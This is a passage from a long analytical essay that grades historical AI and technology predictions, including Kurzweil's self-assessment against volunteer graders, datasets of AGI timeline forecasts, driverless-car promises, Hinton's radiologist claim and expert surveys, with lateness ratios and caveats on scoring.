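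Moravec also expected an economic delay. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that the best experimental supercomputers were already close to human brainpower, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore based his dates for human-level AI on when cheap computers would be powerful enough.

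Kurzweil extended the argument to technology in general. He argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that when engineers exhaust one way of computing, they find another, as they did in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, so exponential growth continues. He counts the genome and the brain as information technologies, and expects our understanding of them to grow exponentially too. This argument is weaker than Moravec's. A chart of past prices can't show whether people will want to wear the computers they can afford, or whether the next method of computing will arrive in time. By around 2000, chip engineers widely expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

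### How Kurzweil got 86%

Most of the famous dates have not yet arrived, so these futurists are best judged by their shorter-range predictions. Kurzweil made by far the most. In his 1990 book he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* then described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in great detail.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147 predictions, or 86%.

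Most of the predictions Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" came true a few years late. For example, he predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. Under the rules used here, that prediction counts as "met late", with a ratio of 1.3. If the "essentially correct" predictions were not counted as correct, his own figure would be 78%.

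Kurzweil defends the looser grade with a scene from a film he made, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would lose his bet, but he suggests that his vision of the future would still have been the correct one, since his critics expect the wait to last centuries. This is a fair point, because a ratio of 1.1 would be remarkable for a thirty-year forecast, and a sceptic who had said "never" would be much further off. But it is a reason to report the delay, which "86% correct" leaves out.

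The number of predictions also varies from count to count. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. By October his count was 147, and an outside assessment later found 172. Splitting a passage into separate predictions can change the score a good deal. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer grader marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a score of 50%, but the whole passage would be wrong if it were treated as one prediction.

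### What outside graders found

Kurzweil reasonably complained that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest. Armstrong (2013) addressed this objection in *Assessing Kurzweil* by having volunteers grade the whole set. Nine people graded statements about 2009 on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false). They could choose how many to grade, and one graded all 172. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly.

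In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, a twenty-year forecast. He had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers graded every one. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The lowest score comes from a critic who checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list to support the 86% figure. The critic counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true as written, and found four correct out of 59.

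| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| The strict critic | 59 due between 1985 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The 7% and the 86% come from different sets of predictions. The Wikipedia list mixes several books and includes many predictions for 2019, which are not among the 147 that Kurzweil graded. The fairest comparison is between Kurzweil and the two volunteer groups, who all graded predictions for 2009 from one book. By the volunteers' grades, he got between 30% and 42% right, less than half of the 86% he claimed. Armstrong still called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because most of the predictions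 were specific enough that random guesses would have done worse.

The volunteers' percentages are rough. They are shares of all the grades given, so volunteers who graded more statements counted for more, although weighting all nine equally made little difference. For 2019, when the grades on each statement are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements are closest to "true" and 32 are closest to "false". Both numbers are low because averages move toward the middle when graders disagree, but there are still far more statements closest to "false" than to "true". The volunteers may also have been unaware of products that did exist, which would have made their grades too harsh.

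Some of the correct predictions were safe. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The five that everyone marked false included several about convincing virtual reality. One reader of the 2009 results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, including speech recognition and translation.

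### When the verdict turns on a word

Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and his graders is over what a few ordinary words mean. He predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets. Most people would say that a phone in a pocket is carried in the clothing, and that the jacket has no computer in it until the owner adds one, so the prediction should be graded "not met".

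Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reported Kurzweil's defence that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie found that they were a niche product, which a market survey expected to reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and 6% of the rest. In his October essay, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to two types of chip, one of them camera sensors. He was right if "commonly used" means common in some products but wrong if it means common among chips in general, so a fair grader might choose "cannot be scored".

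The prediction about translating telephones is harder to judge. Kurzweil concedes that none was on sale at the start of June 2009, but argues that they counted as "commonly used" because several phone apps could translate speech by December. The first app came out in June and another in October, so the technology met the deadline, but it is hard to believe that its use was common by the end of the year.

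Rennie's best example is Kurzweil's claim in a 2005 talk that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings and that images would be written directly onto the retina. The prediction failed if taken literally, and if taken loosely to mean that small devices would take over some of the computer's work, it was already true, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Forecasters can't get credit for foresight under a reading that was already true when they made the prediction.

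### A milder verdict on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, thought futurists deserved a better reputation. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. So he commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they were famous for their stories rather than accurate forecasts.

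In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the writers' nonfiction, and had contractors grade the predictions it found. Karnofsky reports results for predictions about events at least thirty years away. His success rate excludes ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as failures.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with all cases counted |
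|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. On predictions the graders considered difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine" and Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine".

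Many of the grades are open to dispute. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Under this report's rules, few of the undated predictions could be scored. Arb also marked as right a passage saying that computers "may well" help human creativity, which would have been hard to prove wrong. And it initially gave Heinlein credit for predicting that one electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. After a reader objected that autopilots are a different thing, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous and paid the reader $10 under its offer to pay for corrections.

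The choice of writers may have helped too. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay suggested that science fiction that ages badly rarely becomes a classic, so the "Big Three" may have been better forecasters than their rivals.

More usefully, Karnofsky separates accuracy from confidence. He notes that graders found about 45% of the forecasts accurate in *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but still sees some value in being right nearly half the time, decades ahead. The same could be said of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, but much less easily of those for 2019.

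## 2012 to 2015: the first counts of the whole record

Judging how well people in general have predicted AI requires a collection of everyone's predictions, not just those of a few famous forecasters. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for such a collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012.

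### Ninety-five dates

The search included philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies, so most of the 257 entries contain no date. Ninety-five could be read as predictions of when AI would match people. Very few of those included both a year and a probability, so Armstrong had to reduce each one to a single year.

When a predictor gave only a range, Armstrong used its midpoint. When a predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's answer. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines somewhat below human level or far above it, because the database had few of either kind, in about equal numbers. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he released the list with and without his own readings and encouraged others to settle their criteria and then make their own. One entry was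 his 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by it.

The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well. People with the same training who disagree this much are probably not basing their dates on that training.

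Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. This pattern fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A date that close makes the predictor's work seem relevant, but it is far enough off that nobody can prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

The joke still describes only about a third of the predictions. The 16-to-25-year band also includes 20 and 25, round numbers that people might choose for no deeper reason, and the midpoint rule would count "some time in the next forty years" as a prediction of 20 years. Copying is a less likely explanation. In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong said that predictors very rarely cited one another and that many dates looked like individual guesses.

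Armstrong and Sotala also compared the graphs of expert and non-expert predictions by eye, found them almost identical, and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. But they could easily have missed a real difference. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the shares in the band would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. They acknowledged that similar dates don't prove equal accuracy.

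### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007 that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

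That count is hard to interpret because they did not work out how many predictions would fall in a ten-year window by chance. AI Impacts' 2015 *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, allows a better test. If the law were true, a thirty-year-old would tend to predict AI in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so the predicted wait would shrink with age. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

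### Why experts might guess badly

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have these advantages, since they predict rain every day and know by the next day whether they were right.

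Someone predicting human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions. No such machine has ever existed, and the predictor may make only one or two such forecasts in a lifetime and die before the answer is known. The only condition AI forecasters clearly meet is that everyone expects them to make some errors.

Forecasters can improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts, building a model and testing it on nearer events. Kurzweil did some of this, but surprisingly many predictors did not. Armstrong and Sotala give two examples of dates based simply on feeling, I. J. Good's from 1962 and Armstrong's own from 2007. Forecasters still get little feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

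Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from enough labour and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, involve plenty of creative work, yet their makers' release dates are usually only somewhat optimistic. Moravec and others who argue from computing power treat AI as grind. Their arguments work only if nobody needs a new idea once the hardware exists, and many of them never tried to show this.

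Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They took the conjecture's age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. Fourteen years later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had proved it. Two organisations behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

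Even a year earlier, most forecasters had thought something like this was unlikely soon. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. The median answer was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, people who have forecast accurately in scored tournaments.

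The question's rules probably lowered that figure. As the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a solution counts only once the Clay institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 2% for 2027. The forecasts are not yet due, but the proof supports Armstrong and Sotala's point about insight. It also shows that an insight can arrive earlier than forecasters expect, as well as later.

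### Cleaning the list

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that the search had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 dated entries to 65. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that one of the duplicates was Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists, which had apparently been listed a second time under other authors' names.

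AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year with two. One is the earliest year by which, going by the statement, AI is more likely than not to exist. The other is the latest year at which it is still less likely than not. Many statements give only one of these:

| Statement | More likely than not by | Less likely than not until |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | No date | 2080 |
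| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 3000 | No date |

This allows the sceptic in the second row to be counted without naming a date for success. It also avoids a problem with the midpoint rule, which could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing. Its flaw is that it records 3000 for the person in the third row, who may expect AI by 2050.

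The median predicted date was 2037 on the first measure and 2033 on the second, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method. The typical prediction on the first measure was thirty years ahead, so the claim that AI is "always twenty years away" depends partly on how one reads the statements.

Expertise also looked more important once AI Impacts divided people more finely. These are the median dates, again on the first measure, for predictions made since 2000:

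| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median prediction was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. They may have known more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic, and AI Impacts could not tell which. The medians for futurists and the "others" were about seventy years apart, but each group had only six predictions, so one or two people could change the gap a great deal. Armstrong and Sotala's division into experts and non-experts may have hidden such differences by averaging very early dates with very late ones.

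### What the failed predictions can tell us

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala graphed how far in the future these failed predictions had placed AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for all the experts and non-experts. They inferred that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. Armstrong made a stronger claim that August in his blog post *AI timeline predictions*, arguing that if modern experts were well informed, they would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce the same spread of dates as their mistaken predecessors.

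AI Impacts objected that short predictions get more chances to fail. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If AI has not arrived by 2012, the record looks like this:

| Predicted wait | Predictions made | Failed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 |

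Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of all the predictions, even though people's habits never changed. If habits had also stayed the same in the real data, the failed predictions should have looked shorter than the rest. They looked alike, which would suggest that newer predictions follow a different pattern from older ones, nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. With only 15 failures, this is weak evidence either way.

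Comparing old predictions with new ones directly is safer. AI Impacts found that people making predictions before 2000 and those making them since expected AI in about the same number of years. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But most of the predictions came from the same twenty years or so, so they are weak evidence of how opinion changed over the long run.

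The oldest predictions do look more optimistic. The cleaned list has six from before 1980, and in all six the predicted wait was shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64.

Michie's survey suggests the opposite, and its respondents outnumber the other pre-1980 predictions in the database several times over. Its median estimate, roughly fifty years, was longer than those of almost all later surveys. Grace concluded that AI researchers had not simply said "twenty years" every year since the field began.

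Armstrong's method had reduced Michie's whole survey to a single fifty-year prediction, so he reported that nobody before the 1990s had predicted a wait longer than fifty years, although 26 of Michie's respondents had chosen "more than 50 years". The graphs also left out people who thought AI was impossible, because they gave no date. Armstrong noted that this view was common in the early days of computing. Leaving it out makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

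If people really did predict about the same wait in every decade, that would be some evidence that they were ignoring what happened in the meantime, but AI Impacts points out that a reasonable forecaster might do it too. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, should say that it will probably come within about 23 years, and should say the same a year later if nothing has happened. But a long enough wait should make the forecaster doubt the 3%, because with that yearly chance, sixty years would pass without AI only about 16% of the time.

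Armstrong and Sotala's main advice was to be much less certain about any date for AI. Their data support that advice better than they support the view that AI is far off, because unreliable predictions can be too late as well as too early.

### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts used the same database to compare public statements with surveys. It matched seven sets of survey results with statements by roughly similar groups. Three surveys gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements did. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements.

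AI Impacts puts the gap at roughly a decade in one place and at less than a decade in another. The four differences that have a number average just under ten years. If the other three count as zero, the average falls to less than six years.

AI Impacts calls its own comparison "rough and non-rigorous", with good reason. It grouped people by their apparent fields and did not try to control for most other differences between them. One series of interviews appears on both sides. The largest gap comes from the "other" group, which has very few statements. The true gap could also be larger than the measured one. Surveys often ask for the year by which AI is as likely as not to arrive, but a public statement may name a later year than that because it was the year under discussion.

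Sotala had tried a similar comparison in 2013, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, using Michie's survey. The experts in the database were much more optimistic than Michie's respondents. But most of the statements in the database were recent, so the comparison could not separate the effect of speaking in public from the effect of forty years of change in the field.

The gap is wider today. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of top AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. Part of the gap is due to how AGI is defined. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional who ranks above 90% of their peers on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,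 at no more than five times the cost.

Working in the AI industry doesn't seem to explain the rest. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the panel's first results, found no consistent difference between the forecasts of industry staff and those of economists, computer scientists and policy experts. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel reveals little about what most people at those companies believe.

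## 2014 to 2022: driverless cars, radiologists and predictions of slow progress

In 2012 a neural network with many layers easily beat the other programs in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Researchers call the use of such networks deep learning, and within a few years it had also improved speech recognition and translation. Company heads began to predict advances by specific dates only a few years away, and most of these predictions were about driverless cars.

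### Driverless cars within a few years

Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, told *Fortune* in December 2015 that his cars would have "complete autonomy" in about two years. In October 2016 he told reporters that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. On a podcast in February 2019 he said he was certain that by the end of that year Teslas would be able to fetch their owners and drive them to their destination without help. Two months later he told investors that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road "next year for sure". He made similar one-year predictions in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

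At least one columnist, Cringely (2019), correctly predicted that self-driving cars wouldn't happen that year "no matter what Elon says".

Other executives gave themselves more time. In August 2016 Mark Fields, then head of Ford, announced that the company would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals working in a ride-hailing service by 2021. The next month, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote in an essay that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, was more cautious. He told journalists in Tokyo in July 2014 that cars that needed no human were a long way from commercial reality, and promised only that a Nissan would get through city crossroads without the driver intervening by 2020.

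| Speaker | Prediction | Due date | Verdict | Lateness ratio by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosn, 2014 | Nissans handle city crossroads | End of 2020 | Not met | At least 1.9 |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas have complete autonomy | December 2017 | Not met | At least 5.5 |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the US | End of 2017 | Not met | At least 8 |
| Fields, 2016 | Ford has a driverless car in a ride-hailing service | End of 2021 | Not met | At least 1.9 |
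| Zimmer, 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Not met | At least 2 |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | End of 2025 | Not met | At least 1.1 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Not met | At least 4.5 |

The verdict on Musk's promised drive is arguable. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner reported driving from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over from the software. If that is close enough to what Musk promised, the verdict becomes "met late", by eight years.

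The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. He doesn't count a car as driverless if people can help it remotely, so a more lenient grader might decide that a few of the eighteen came true late.

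Robotaxis did arrive, mainly from Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Six years later it operated in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, compared with more than 800 million for Lyft in 2024. Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet, listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars in its ten largest areas.

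Tesla is well behind Waymo. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in every car, and the fleet there did not seem to be running without supervision until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

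The gap is closing in places. In one week that October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, though Waymo's still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). By late November, the Texas register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and riders had spotted 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Even with the ordinary Model Y cars that Tesla also uses as taxis, the total is far below the million that Musk promised for 2020.

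### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group built the network that won the 2012 contest, spoke at a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might be ten. His prediction therefore ran until autumn 2026.

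Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on what "better than radiologists" means. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, a Google program read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists did. If Hinton meant only that programs would outperform radiologists on some tests, he was right well before the due date. But that alone would be no reason to stop training radiologists, so his advice to stop training them implies that he meant the whole job, in which case the verdict is "not met".

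The advice turned out badly. An American doctor who ignored it and began training in 2017 would have qualified in about 2022, during a shortage of radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000. By then US regulators had approved hundreds of AI programs for radiology, but most detect only one or a few conditions, and radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients.

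Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a radiologist and an AI to read most scans together.

### Musk's warnings about AI

Musk also gave dates for AI in general. In a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, he wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or ten at most. The comment disappeared soon afterwards. His prediction cannot be scored, because a risk can exist without anything happening, and he didn't explain what would count as seriously dangerous.

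In July 2020 he made a more definite prediction, telling *The New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this didn't mean that "everything goes to hell", only that things would get "unstable or weird". At the deadline in July 2025, the best models beat most people at many written tasks but still could not do much of the work that people do, so the verdict is "not met". If the models of late 2026 are judged to qualify, the verdict becomes "met late", with a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.3. Either way, this prediction was much closer to being right than his predictions about cars.

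In May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. That prediction is not yet due, and starting in 2024 he gave earlier dates.

### Go and the survey of 352 researchers

Some software specialists, unlike the car executives, expected progress to be slower than it was. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, when a machine would beat a top player on equal terms. Coulom said maybe ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the recent rate of improvement and gave the same rough figure. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

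Coulom's estimate gets a lateness ratio of about 0.2. The verdict is "met on time" because he predicted that the event would happen, not that it wouldn't. That verdict doesn't reflect the size of his error, which is proportionally as large as promising something in one year that takes five. DeepMind helped spread the story that people had thought the feat was a decade away, and it had an interest in making the surprise look big, but both estimates date from before the event.

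The best record of the field's expectations is the 2016 survey that Levermore checked. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, and repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with events up to 2023. The table gives the median predicted years for some of the milestones, with outcomes up to late 2026 for the two mathematics milestones.

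| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
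| Match the top entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest, with human guidance |

In 2023 the first survey looked very accurate. By Alexander's count, the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range of dates they had been 90% sure of. The second survey was much less accurate. All nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 came sooner than the researchers expected, and eight came sooner than they had thought at all likely. The chatbot ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away. The researchers had also given future dates for things that had already happened, such as the poker win.

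Alexander suspects that the researchers were partly choosing numbers that sounded reasonable. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, as if people were partly accounting for the time that had passed and partly repeating "about six years". The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. The 2016 group gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question.

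The even score of six and six was also partly due to when Alexander counted. By 2023 a milestone forecast for 2020 could already be late, but the error in a forecast for 2051 could hardly show until somebody reached the milestone. The largest errors appeared later. In November 2025 DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, well above the best student, which gives the 2016 forecast a ratio of about 0.3. For theorems the ratio is about 0.2 if we count the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. A strict grader could refuse to count it, since the survey's full wording required AI to prove theorems routinely, without help, and to choose them itself.

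### Deep learning "hits a wall"

Between 2018 and 2022 several prominent people told the public that deep learning was nearing its limits. Gary Marcus wrote in January 2018 that it might be approaching a wall, and in March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. ChatGPT came out that November. If Marcus meant that progress was about to slow, he was badly wrong. But much of his argument was that larger networks would keep producing false statements, and they still do. He gave no date or measure, so neither statement can be scored.

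In May 2022 Marcus made a prediction that can be checked. He offered to bet Musk $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would pass fewer than three of five tests: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Musk did not take the bet. The prediction is not yet due, though AI has made a lot of progress on the last two tests.

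Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, made a more checkable claim to *Wired* in December 2019. He said the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold each year and had reached seven figures, but could not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and Brooks now puts the cost of training new models in the billions. Companies were willing to pay more than Pesenti predicted, so the verdict is "not met".

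Predictions of slow progress are rare in collections of failed predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 predictions and classifies only two as too pessimistic. Such a list is bound to contain few of them, because people who expect slow progress seldom give a deadline. One of the two also doesn't belong there. Keenable says Brooks predicted that the era of deep learning would end by 2020, but he predicted that the popular press would start running stories by then saying it was over. *MIT Technology Review* ran one in January 2019, so his prediction was roughly right, although the story itself was wrong.

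Few people said in public how capable language models were about to become, though the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did in a 2021 essay.

### Brooks's yearly scorecards

Brooks once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot. In a September 2017 essay, he argued that AGI was "far, far further away" than many pundits said (Brooks, 2017). As evidence, he noted that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. That gap closed quickly. According to Alexander's grading, AI could write simple algorithms in Python by 2021. The essay's claim about AGI has no date, so it cannot be scored.

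On 1 January 2018, Brooks began attaching dates to his predictions. He based *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) on the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. He promised to grade the list every January until 2050, when he will be 95, and has done so every year since without changing the original wording.

In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, too optimistic. He had expected that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot delivering parcels from van to front door, but nobody has. He also correctly predicted in 2018 that AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from papers already published, although he did not foresee that it would be language models.

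Brooks's format makes his predictions easier to get right than they sound. Most of his dates are given as "no earlier than", so his prediction that driverless cars will get their own lanes no earlier than 2021 is correct even if they never do. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars gives a year by which something will happen. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in "grave danger".

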